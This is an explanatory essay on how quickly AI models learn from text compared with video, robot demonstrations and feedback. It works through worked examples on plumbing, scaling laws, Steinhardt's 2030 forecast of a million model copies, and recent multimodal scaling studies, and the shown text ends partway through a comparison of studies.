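# Learning from Video, Demonstration and Feedback Compared with Reading Text, and What It Means for Forecasts of AI Learning Speed

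## What it means for a machine to learn quickly

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program acquires an ability from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are language models, which hold conversations, write software and solve mathematics problems, and learn to do so mostly from text. A leading model trains for weeks or months on tens of thousands to perhaps a million times as many words as a person encounters before adulthood. Some forecasters assume that AI can learn anything at this speed.

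Plumbing shows why that may not follow. A model could train on every plumbing manual in print within hours, and could then explain how to fit a compression joint, list the usual causes of low pressure and recite the building code. It would still not be a plumber, because manuals contain very little about how the work feels, such as how a seized nut feels just before it gives. The closest they get is an instruction like "hand-tight plus a quarter turn". Suppose the model also trained on plumbers at work, using film from head-mounted cameras, records of hand movements and notes of whether each joint held. Computers might be able to process this data as fast as the manuals, but somebody would have to film the plumbers first. Finding out whether a joint held could also take months, because one that looks sound at first may start to drip later.

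### How a model learns from data

A model is a large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main parameters as the strengths of connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Training sets these numbers through a loop, which Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) describes in the same terms for chatbots and robots. The model takes an input and makes a prediction, and the training program compares the prediction with the correct answer. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in whichever direction would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next example.

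Given the sentence "Close the valve before you loosen the nut" without its last word, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. If it gives "nut" 20 per cent, the loss, which is the usual measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 1.61. If adjusting the model raises the probability to 25 per cent, the loss falls to 1.39. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, which here falls from 5 to 4, equivalent to going from a random choice among five words to one among four.

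Developers measure training data in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word or, in models that process images, a small patch of an image. Text is unusually convenient for this kind of training because it already contains the answers. Potter points out that one passage yields many exercises, since the training program can cut it at any point and have the model predict what comes next.

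Developers run the loop in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict an enormous, general body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards the field's other techniques mostly as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

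Post-training is a smaller round of training that follows pretraining and fits the model to particular tasks or to a particular robot. One form keeps the same training loop and changes only the data. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as training on a much smaller, hand-picked set of demonstrations with the same measure of error.

In what roboticists call behavioural cloning, a model learns to copy the actions recorded in demonstrations. In Potter's example, a person steers a pair of robot arms by remote control, or teleoperation. The recording pairs the camera images and joint positions at each moment with the movement that came next. The model predicts that movement, perhaps as a set of joint angles, and the training program compares the prediction with what the operator did. This is the same process as in the valve-and-nut exercise, except that a person had to operate the robot to produce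 every answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts without an answer key, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic test can score a piece of code in moments, but scoring work on a pipe requires checking the pipe itself.

### Recording, processing and waiting for results

The phrase "learning speed" conflates three periods of time. Recording time is how long it takes to produce the data, such as the hours plumbers spend working on camera. Processing time is how long computers take to train on existing data. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the result that shows whether it was right. With text, authors did the writing long ago, and predicting the next word involves no feedback delay because the answer is already in the file. That leaves only processing time, which more chips can reduce.

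An invented example shows how little that helps elsewhere. Suppose a model needs 8 million hours of filmed work to become a competent plumber, and training on that footage takes eight days. A company that films 1,000 plumbers, each working 2,000 hours a year, needs four years to collect it. Doubling the company's computers would save four days, while doubling the number of plumbers would save two years.

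Amdahl's law states that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than that part's share of the total time. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

Extra equipment lets a lab run more trials at once, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each result. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports on the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for chemical synthesis, where a trial can mean baking compounds at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit for three hours. One furnace running around the clock would yield at most eight such results a day. A hundred furnaces would yield up to 800, but the lab could still complete only eight rounds a day in which each round builds on the results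 of the last. The A-Lab is installing a furnace system that tracks the reaction from moment to moment, so that researchers can learn much more from each bake and adjust it partway through.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that a fast enough intelligence would notice the wait for experimental results and try to shorten it. It might engineer bacteria that respond quickly to radio commands, or skip a test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. That is a fair point where a designer can over-build, as when a plumber unsure of the water pressure fits pipe rated for the highest. It seems weaker for skills that depend on touch, because allowing for ten possibilities does not reveal how much force a particular corroded thread will take.

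### Speed and sample efficiency

A machine's rate of learning is the skill it gains per day. This equals the amount of experience it gets per day multiplied by its sample efficiency, which is the skill it gains from each unit of experience. Today's models get a great deal of experience per day, but their sample efficiency is rather low.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares self-driving cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Even counting a teenager's 16 years of moving about the physical world, he finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. The comparison is loose because the companies wanted a better driver than the average teenager, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

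Patel argues that the human genome is too small to store a pretrained brain, in answer to the common reply that evolution did our training for us. The genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Patel grants that the genome could still encode a better learning procedure. If that explains the human advantage, engineers might one day copy it.

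Poor sample efficiency does little harm where data are plentiful. A model can train on all the public code in the world, far more than a person could read before starting work as a programmer, and its developer spreads the cost of training over billions of sessions with users.

When data are scarce, sample efficiency matters more than computing speed. The imaginary plumbing model needed 8 million hours of film, which took four years to collect. An apprentice working 2,000 hours a year might need 8,000 hours, which also takes four years. The model's computers can process a million hours of film a day, but it takes as long to train as the apprentice because the apprentice learns a thousand times more from each hour. The company can then copy the model's skill to every robot of the same build, which nobody can do with an apprentice. Making the model ten times more sample-efficient would reduce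 the film needed to 800,000 hours and the filming time to about five months, which no increase in computing speed could do.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that AI needs much more data than a person to learn a new skill, so it is weak in fields with little data. The essay also distinguishes the quantity of data from its coverage, meaning whether the data include the skill at all, and gives operating factory machines as an example of a skill that may be missing. Another thousand plumbing manuals would add quantity but hardly any coverage. But Forethought expects AI systems to invent far more sample-efficient ways of learning, so the present weakness may not be permanent.

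### Scaling laws

To estimate how much data a skill will take, researchers use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error or success to its size, its data or its computing power. They train a series of models on larger and larger amounts of data, measure the error of each and fit a curve through the points. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives the usual form for data:

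L = E + B / D^β

L is the loss and D is the amount of data. E is the floor, the error that more data cannot remove. The researchers fit B and β to their measurements, and β governs how quickly the removable error shrinks as data increases. The table below applies the formula to an imaginary robot that fits pipe joints, using invented figures. The floor is 4 per cent and β is about 0.3, so ten times as much data halves the removable error.

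| Hours of recorded work | Removable error | Total error | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 points | 20% | – |
| 1,000 | 8 points | 12% | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 8% | 4 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 6% | 2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1 point | 5% | 1 point |

The first 900 extra hours remove eight points of error, while the last 900,000, or 450 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, remove one. Each tenfold increase in data still removes half the remaining removable error. Ten times more data means more computing if the data are already on a server, but ten times more recording if people have to perform the work. Some measurements fit a simpler rule, log-linear scaling, in which each tenfold increase adds a fixed gain, say from 40 per cent success to 50 and then to 60.

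A larger model can only partly make up for limited data. The fuller version of the formula adds a separate term for model size to the data term. If the whole 4-point floor in the table arose because the model was too small, an infinitely large model would remove it and could reach a total error of 8 per cent with 1,000 hours of data, where the small model needed 10,000. *The data black hole at the center of AI* does the same calculation with the constants from Chinchilla, an influential study of scaling in language models, and also finds a saving of about tenfold. That is far smaller than the human advantage, which Patel puts at a factor of thousands to millions.

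Children seem to follow a different learning curve. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months and found that they learned more from each further stretch of language than from the one before. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo. On a scale where 1 means that every hearing counts the same, the five groups of children scored between 10.6 and 13.3. Small language models of the 2019 GPT-2 design, trained on 24 million words of speech to children, scored around 1, with the same constant proportional returns as in the table. The data on children are parents' reports of the words their children say, and GPT-2 is far less capable than current systems, so the exact contrast may not hold, but it suggests that part of human sample efficiency is learned.

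A scaling law also describes a single training recipe, and a better recipe moves the curve, so the flat end of a curve like the one in the table is not a fixed limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of successive years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient. At the frontier, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that their loss on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

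Those gains are in predicting text and code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), defines pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and finds it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The paper gives no value of β for fitting pipes. To measure one, somebody has to record the work, train a model on larger and larger parts of the recordings, and count the leaks in the pipes it fits each time.

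## Why machines learn from text so much faster than people read

People have already written the text a model learns from, so a developer only has to wait for computers to process it. Suppose a language model's training set holds 20 trillion tokens, a fairly typical size today. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 15 trillion words. Someone reading 300 words a minute, a normal speed for a practised adult, would need 50 billion minutes to read them all. That is about 95,000 years of reading without sleep, or about 285,000 years at eight hours a day.

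Published training set sizes vary a good deal around that figure. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic text written by other models. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained on 33 trillion, or about 157,000 years of nonstop reading. Counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, because each splits text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, some of which span several words. The same amount of text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under the rules used for comparable models.

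Developers say much less about what the training text contains than about its size. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 27 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download but whose training data and code mostly stay private. For 23 of the models, the documentation stated the size of the training set, but for none did it describe the mix of subjects in enough detail to meet the audit's standard. An outsider can therefore work out how long 33 trillion tokens would take to read, but not how many of them cover a particular subject, such as plumbing.

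### How much text is left

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for repeated training on the same text. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be about a ninth of the central figure. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that training sets would grow to match the stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more data than their size called for. Data Stewards reports that the 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey of AI, still cites those years.

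The supply of text grows much more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030, or about 7 per cent a year. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A developer who has used up the existing text is therefore limited again by recording time, which here means the time people need to write more.

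Developers can put off that wait by selecting better text from what they have. The twelvefold gain in compute efficiency that Patel and Han measured came from better data. Developers can also have models write new text, which replaces recording time with computing time. This risks model collapse, in which models deteriorate from training on other models' output. To avoid this, DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data.

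### What makes text so convenient

Using existing text saves developers the time it would take to record the material themselves. If people wrote all 15 trillion words in the example at 500 finished words an hour, the writing took 30 billion hours, or 15 million person-years at 2,000 working hours a year.

Writers have also worked out much of what a learner would otherwise have to infer from examples. "Turn off the water before you cut the pipe" conveys in nine words a lesson from many flooded kitchens. A learner discovering the rule from film would need to watch some of the floods and work out what they had in common.

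Training compresses the text further. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because a good code gives short labels to likely words and long ones to unlikely words. A word the model gave a 25 per cent probability takes about two bits to store, and a word at 50 per cent takes one. To store a repair manual in fewer bits, the model has to learn whatever helps it predict the next word, including facts about pipes.

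The machine's speed comes mainly from processing text in parallel. Because a whole passage is already on file, the training program can test the model's next-word predictions at every position in it at once. DeepSeek's largest model trained on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, an amount that would take a person more than five months to read nonstop. The program uses all the tokens in a batch to calculate one combined adjustment to the model's parameters. Training on 33 trillion tokens took at least 350,000 such adjustments.

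In a language task, the text is also the action to be learned. A model that can predict the next word of a letter to a landlord can write the whole letter by producing its predictions one after another. Predicting the next image in a video of a plumber, however, does not give a robot the commands to send to its motors.

Even in office work, the finished text can leave out the actions that led to it. A computer program on a public website rarely comes with the searches, failed tests and corrections that went into it. For its newer model, the A.X K2 team substantially increased the share of data on software engineering and multi-step work, including step-by-step records of software tool use. Such records have to be made, but computers can make them without anyone doing physical work.

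### A million copies learning together

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the forecast "What will GPT-2030 look like?". He extrapolated trends in computing power, data and speed to describe a leading language model of 2030. He argued that one of its advantages would be learning in parallel, a point he credited to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer.

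All copies of a model start with the same parameters. In Steinhardt's scheme, each copy talks to a different user, calculates how its parameters should change based on that conversation, and sends the change to a central server. The server averages the changes from all the copies and applies the result to each copy.

A million copies working at human speed would together gain a million hours of experience, or 114 years, every hour. In a day they would gain a million days, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500 years. Those figures count all 24 hours of each day. At 2,000 working hours per year, a day's experience would come to 12,000 person-years.

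Steinhardt reached the figure of a million copies in two ways, the first of which starts from computing power. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, and running it on one token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The computation used for training could therefore have run the model on about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at about 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, so 900 billion tokens is about 3,400 years of work at human speed.

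Steinhardt then projected that a leading training run in 2030 would use 10²⁸ calculations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. The computation needed for training depends on the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, while the computation needed to run it on one token depends on size alone. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, developers should increase size and data in step, so each grows with the square root of computing power, and the ratio of training computation to computation per token grows about 180-fold. Steinhardt adjusted upwards because GPT-3 was about four times too large for the computing power used to train it, and downwards because text might run short. He settled on 1.8 million years of work, with an even chance that the true figure would be between 400,000 and 10 million. If training lasted at most 1.2 years, the same chips could run at least 1.5 million copies at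 once.

The other calculation starts from the number of users, since a company whose model serves a million people at any one moment must already be running the equivalent of a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. Assuming a few minutes of generated text per user, Steinhardt estimated its output at only about 50,000 person-days of text a day. He thought a twentyfold increase, to about 250 million daily users and a million person-days, was fairly plausible.

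### How many lessons fit into one adjustment

Pooling the experience of a million copies would be pointless if most of it went to waste in the averaging. Each example suggests an adjustment that is partly useful and partly a quirk of that example. Averaging over more examples cancels out the quirks. Once they have mostly gone, further examples confirm what the training program already has. The batch size at which this starts to matter is the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues described the effect in 2018 with a simple formula:

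progress per adjustment = P / (1 + C / B)

With a batch of the critical size, a single adjustment makes half the maximum possible progress. Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size takes ten times the data and yields 5.5 times the progress. The next tenfold increase yields only 1.8 times the progress.

Steinhardt pointed out that developers routinely used batches in the millions and expected little loss below the critical batch size. DeepSeek's batches are consistent with that. At 500 tokens a minute each, a million copies would fill a batch of 94.4 million tokens in about 11 seconds, so the server could make about 7,600 adjustments a day, each based on a full batch.

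The critical size depends on how varied the data are. If a million robots all fitted the same joint under the same sink, they would send back nearly identical data, and most of it would add almost nothing. A million conversations with different people should be much more varied.

### Where a million days of experience would come from

Steinhardt calculates from computing power how many tokens the copies could process. For that to amount to 2,500 years of learning a day, each copy would also need a day's worth of new material every day. A million copies processing 500 tokens a minute would get through 720 billion tokens a day and use up the entire 300-trillion-token stock of public text in about 14 months.

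Learning also takes more computing power than running. Steinhardt's rule of thumb is that adjusting the parameters takes twice as much computation as producing an output. A copy that learns from everything it processes therefore needs about three times the computing power of one that only produces outputs. The computing power that runs his 1.5 million copies would support about 500,000 that also learn.

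The calculation from users includes a source of new experience, but Steinhardt measured it by the text the model generates. The model can learn mainly from the user's side of the conversation. If someone asks how to stop a tap dripping, gets an answer and closes the window, the transcript contains one question from the user and doesn't show whether the tap stopped dripping. A person-day of generated text could therefore contain much less than a person-day of experience.

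Steinhardt wrote that physical data cost much more to collect than digital data. He therefore expected models to learn physical skills more slowly, and was unsure whether a model would master them by 2030. Sharing updates would still help robots of the same build. A million of them could gather the imaginary plumbing model's 8 million hours in one eight-hour shift, but someone would first have to build the robots and find enough pipes for them to work on.

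### Volume and exploration

A reader commenting on the forecast on LessWrong, an online forum, objected to measuring this learning in human years. People who study something look for what they do not know, test their weak points and follow a line of thought for years. A model that learns from feedback on its answers gets only the questions people ask it. The reader added that people tend to ask for things they expect the model to do well, so it gets little practice at what it most needs to improve. The model might learn a great deal, but its knowledge would not resemble a person's after 2,500 years of study.

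This argument seems right that Steinhardt's figure measures how much experience the copies get and is a poor guide to how well that experience is chosen. The argument is less convincing as a limit on what machines can learn, because a developer can decide what the copies practise. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using demonstrations and then reinforcement learning, and combined their skills in a single model. A developer could likewise search conversations for signs of failure and have the copies practise similar problems.

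The point about following one line of thought is harder to answer. A person in the tenth year of work on a problem can use what they learned in the ninth, while a million copies working for a day each have only their own day's work to build on until the server combines their results. That could happen thousands of times a day if a program can mark each attempt within seconds. When results are slow to appear, adding copies does not add rounds of learning, just as adding furnaces would not at the A-Lab.

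### The speed assumptions in late 2026

Computing power has grown faster than Steinhardt expected. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing the New York Times, reports that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ calculations, a tenth of Steinhardt's figure for 2030. At the present growth of five times a year, a leading run would reach 10²⁸ in about a year and a half, some two years ahead of Steinhardt's forecast. Parallel processing also has room to grow. Epoch AI estimated that unavoidable delays between one adjustment and the next would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² calculations, at least 3,000 times the GPT-6 Astra figure.

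Training runs also seem unlikely to exceed Steinhardt's limit of 1.2 years. Epoch AI found that leading runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If his 1.8 million years of work came from a nine-month run, the chips could run 2.4 million copies of the model.

Data may be the tighter constraint. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computing power as running it on one, so the computing power used to train DeepSeek's largest model on 33 trillion tokens could run it on about 99 trillion. At Steinhardt's rate of thought, that is about 377,000 years of work, just below his range for 2030. By the same arithmetic, his central figure of 1.8 million years implies training on about 160 trillion tokens, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock of text.

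Models already learn from existing text at something like the forecast speed. If DeepSeek's training run lasted 100 days, the model took in 330 billion tokens a day. About 460,000 people thinking at 500 tokens a minute would get through the same number in a day. That equals roughly 1,250 years of experience, half the daily amount Steinhardt forecast for 2030.

Models' predictions are also improving faster. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI, which means that perplexity used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and now falls by about 14 per cent a year. This does not show that the models learn more from each token, since they may also have had more data and computing power.

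Learning from users as they work is less developed. *DeepSeek-V4* lists online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters during use, among the approaches researchers have yet to explore. If a developer instead saves what it learns from users for the next training run, a lesson from one conversation reaches other copies of the model only when the next version is released.

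## What an hour of video costs to process and what it teaches

Text needs little preparation before training because it is already a string of symbols. Video is a grid of pixels that changes many times a second, and a developer has to decide how much of it to keep before a model can learn from it. That decision can change the amount of computation needed to process an hour of video by a factor of a thousand.

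### Turning film into tokens

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, kept one frame per second of video, shrank each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, and cut it into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 square patches. An encoder, a separate model already trained on images, turned each patch into one token, a list of numbers describing what the patch shows.

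At that rate an hour of film becomes 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens. If somebody talks throughout at 160 words a minute, the transcript has 9,600 words, or about 12,800 tokens. The pictures therefore take 72 times as many tokens as the words.

A computer can process many video frames in parallel, as it does with text, so it doesn't have to watch at playing speed. DeepSeek's largest model would have processed 330 billion tokens a day if its training had run for 100 days. At that rate, an hour of video takes a quarter of a second, and a day of training covers about 41 years of footage. These figures leave out the encoder's work and assume that training on a video token takes as much compute as training on a text token.

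Keeping so little of the film loses fast events and fine detail. A nut that slips from a plumber's fingers at sink height hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames taken a second apart. If the picture shows an area two metres wide, each pixel covers nine millimetres, which is too coarse to show the threads on a half-inch pipe, about two millimetres apart. Keeping 24 frames a second would capture the nut's fall but would use 24 times as many tokens.

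### How much video there is

The research firm Omdia estimates that YouTube held 29 billion videos in December 2025, totaling 280,000 years of footage, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, that is about 2,300 trillion tokens, or nearly 70 times DeepSeek's training set. An eighth of the collection, 35,000 years, would come to about 280 trillion tokens, close to the central estimate for all usable public text.

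Nobody outside Google can count YouTube's videos directly. TechSpot reports that researchers tried more than 18 trillion random video addresses, found about 10,000 real videos and estimated a total of 14.8 billion in mid-2024. That is half Omdia's figure for a year and a half later. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the whole internet held about 10 trillion seconds of video, or 317,000 years, which is compatible with Omdia's figure for YouTube's total running time.

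The encoding method matters far more than these uncertainties. Epoch AI noted that the Chameleon model used 1,024 tokens per image. Epoch's central guess for future encoders was the equivalent of 22 text tokens per image or second of video. The table applies several settings to Omdia's 280,000 years.

| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens per hour | Tokens for all of YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
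| 1 | 22 | 79,000 | 190 trillion |
| 1 | 256 | 920,000 | 2.3 quadrillion |
| 1 | 1,024 | 3.7 million | 9 quadrillion |
| 24 | 256 | 22 million | 54 quadrillion |
| 24 | 1,024 | 88 million | 220 quadrillion |

At DeepSeek's assumed pace and without more chips, the first row would take about 19 months to process, the second row 19 years, and the last row 1,800 years.

### What a four-year-old has seen

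Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a recent version of his argument. All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* gives the calculation for the child, which multiplies 16,000 waking hours by roughly one megabyte a second through the optic nerve.

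In an older version, as Le (2025) summarises it in *Model Distillation*, LeCun assumed that each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. That gave the child about 10¹⁵ bytes, against 10¹³ for the largest language models, and LeCun put the child's advantage at 50 times.

The child no longer leads because LeCun has cut his estimate of what the eyes take in from 20 megabytes a second to one, and because training sets have grown. At six bytes a word, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to about 150 trillion bytes. A child's 16,000 hours of seeing, at one megabyte a second, come to 58 trillion bytes. A large language model now takes in more bytes than the child sees, so the comparison no longer supports LeCun's conclusion.

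LeCun also argues that text leaves out everyday physics. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. The object will obviously move too, but LeCun believed no text explained this and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, language models were answering the question correctly. They may have inferred the answer from descriptions of similar events or learned it from people discussing LeCun's example, but either way it was available in text.

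They had learned the part of the physics that can be stated in a sentence. The feel of a seized nut, or how hard someone can jerk the table before a tall vase tips over, is much harder to put into words.

### Bytes, predictability and usefulness

A common reply to LeCun is that most of the bytes the child takes in are redundant, since a kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next. LeCun agrees that video is more redundant than text but, according to Le, sees this as an advantage. Self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as in next-word prediction, needs redundancy to work.

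The number of bytes in a video is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. Uncompressed, an hour of random static takes up as many bytes as an hour of a blank wall at the same resolution. A model can learn nothing from the static, which has no redundancy, because no frame helps predict the next, while the wall is so redundant that a model learns all it can within a few frames.

A model can learn only the patterns it can discover in a video, and only some of those help with a particular job. In an hour of video of a plumber tightening joints under a sink, a model could predict the back of the cupboard from the first frame but would never be able to predict the glints on the wet pipe. It could quickly learn that the wrench turns with the hand. An apprentice, though, would benefit mostly from the few seconds when each nut stops turning.

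LeCun had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before the same idea succeeded with text. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why video proved so much harder. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for the next video frame. The number of possible pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 360,000 digits. A model that must make a single prediction tends to produce a blurry average of the possible frames.

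LeCun's remedy is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The model learns to turn each frame into an abstract description and to predict the next description instead of the next picture. The description can leave out the glints and keep the wrench. Training is difficult because the model can make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same description.

*Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off*, a post on LessWrong, forecasts that general AI will be delayed because it will need input several orders of magnitude larger than text, with a similar increase in computing power. The forecast is based on the size of video, since a scene that a few kilobytes of text can describe takes megabytes to film. Commenters replied that software can already reduce a scene to a map of objects with their positions and the places where a robot could grip them, and that computing need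 not grow in proportion to the input. Such a map works if someone knows in advance which details matter. For example, a map that lists a nut and its size may leave out the corrosion that will make it stick.

### Training on text and film from the start

Developers usually add images to a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the images teach it. Tong and colleagues, with LeCun among the senior authors, trained models from scratch on text, images and video. For text, the models predicted the next token. For images and video, they used diffusion, in which the program adds random noise to a frame's tokens and the model learns to remove it, using earlier frames as context.

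This approach partly follows LeCun's advice, since the model predicts the encoder's descriptions of patches rather than the pixels. Models trained directly on pixels generated worse images, but they were closer to the other models at answering questions about pictures.

The main comparison used a model with 2.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One version trained on 520 billion tokens of text. Others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video without any words, images with captions, or a mixture that also included records of robots moving. At 921,600 tokens an hour, 520 billion tokens of video is about 64 years of footage.

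The model trained on video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did. On a separate collection of notes that was less like the training text, all the mixtures did slightly worse than text alone. Captioned images harmed text prediction the most, and Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions were the cause. They measured how much different sets of captions differed from ordinary web text and found that the sets that differed more did more harm. But the model needed captioned images to learn to answer questions about pictures and to generate pictures from descriptions.

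Training on sixty-four years of film therefore barely changed how well the model predicted text. If text lacked much of everyday physics, one might expect film to help a model predict sentences about things falling and breaking. But the test could easily miss such an effect, because it averages over all kinds of text and few sentences depend on physics.

Video helped more with visual tasks. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about pictures. They trained others on 20 billion tokens of the same data plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed models answered more accurately than the first model.

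### Predicting the view after a move

The researchers also used recordings from robots with cameras to test whether general training helps a model predict the results of actions. Each example consisted of four frames, a movement written as numbers in text, and the view after the movement.

In the test, the model received a starting view and a picture of a goal. A planning program generated 120 random two-second sequences of eight movements, and the model predicted what the robot would see after each. The program picked the five sequences whose predicted final view looked most like the goal and averaged their movements. The researchers then measured how far this plan differed from the route the robot had actually taken.

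A model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot recordings and 50 billion of ordinary film planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of robot recordings alone. A second experiment fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of robot recordings from 0.1 to 25 per cent. Accuracy hardly improved once the share passed 1 per cent, which is 2 billion tokens, or about 8 million frames.

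This is encouraging for anyone short of specialised recordings, because most of the training can use film that already exists. But this task suits online film unusually well, because the view from a moving robot changes in much the same way as the view from any moving camera, and the internet is full of such film. Online film shows much less about how hard to turn a nut, and it rarely comes with action labels.

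### What "data-hungry" means

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Tong and colleagues trained models of various sizes on the same budget and found which size gave the lowest error. They repeated this with larger budgets and fitted two formulas, in which N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the computing budget:

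best N ∝ C^a and best D ∝ C^b, where a + b = 1

For language, a was 0.47 and b was 0.53, so model size and data should grow at almost the same rate, as under the Chinchilla scaling law. For vision, a was 0.37 and b was 0.63. If the compute budget grows a hundredfold, the best language model becomes about 9 times larger and trains on 11 times as much data, while the best vision model becomes 5.5 times larger and needs 18 times as much data.

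"More data-hungry" refers to this faster growth, not to a picture token taking more compute to process than a word. The exponents measure how quickly the need for data grows as models get larger, not how much data a vision model needs to begin with. Tong and colleagues calculated that, relative to a model with a billion parameters, the ratio of vision data to language data would rise 14-fold at 100 billion parameters and 51-fold at a trillion.

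Suppose the billion-parameter model needs 20 billion text tokens and 20 billion image tokens. A trillion-parameter model would then need about 48 trillion text tokens and 2.5 quadrillion image tokens, and the latter is slightly more than all of YouTube at one frame a second. Processing that much would take about 21 years at DeepSeek's assumed pace, and recording any new video would add to that.

A single model that learns both has to compromise on size, because the size that suits its vision data is wrong for its text. A mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks, eases the problem. With this design, the exponents for parameters and data became 0.41 and 0.59 for language and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. Language now needed more data, while vision needed as much as before. By the same calculation, the ratio at a trillion active parameters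 would rise about tenfold instead of 51-fold.

These extrapolations reach far beyond the experiments, which went up to about 10²¹ calculations, a millionth of what it took to train GPT-6 Astra. The researchers also measured visual error on still images, so the exponents do not show how much video a model needs to learn about movement.

### Studies that disagree

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, reached nearly the opposite result. The team trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of images. For visual material, the exponent for model size was between 0.62 and 0.69, and the exponent for data was between 0.31 and 0.38. A hundredfold increase in computing power would then call for a model about 18 to 24 times larger but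 only 4 to 6 times as much data.

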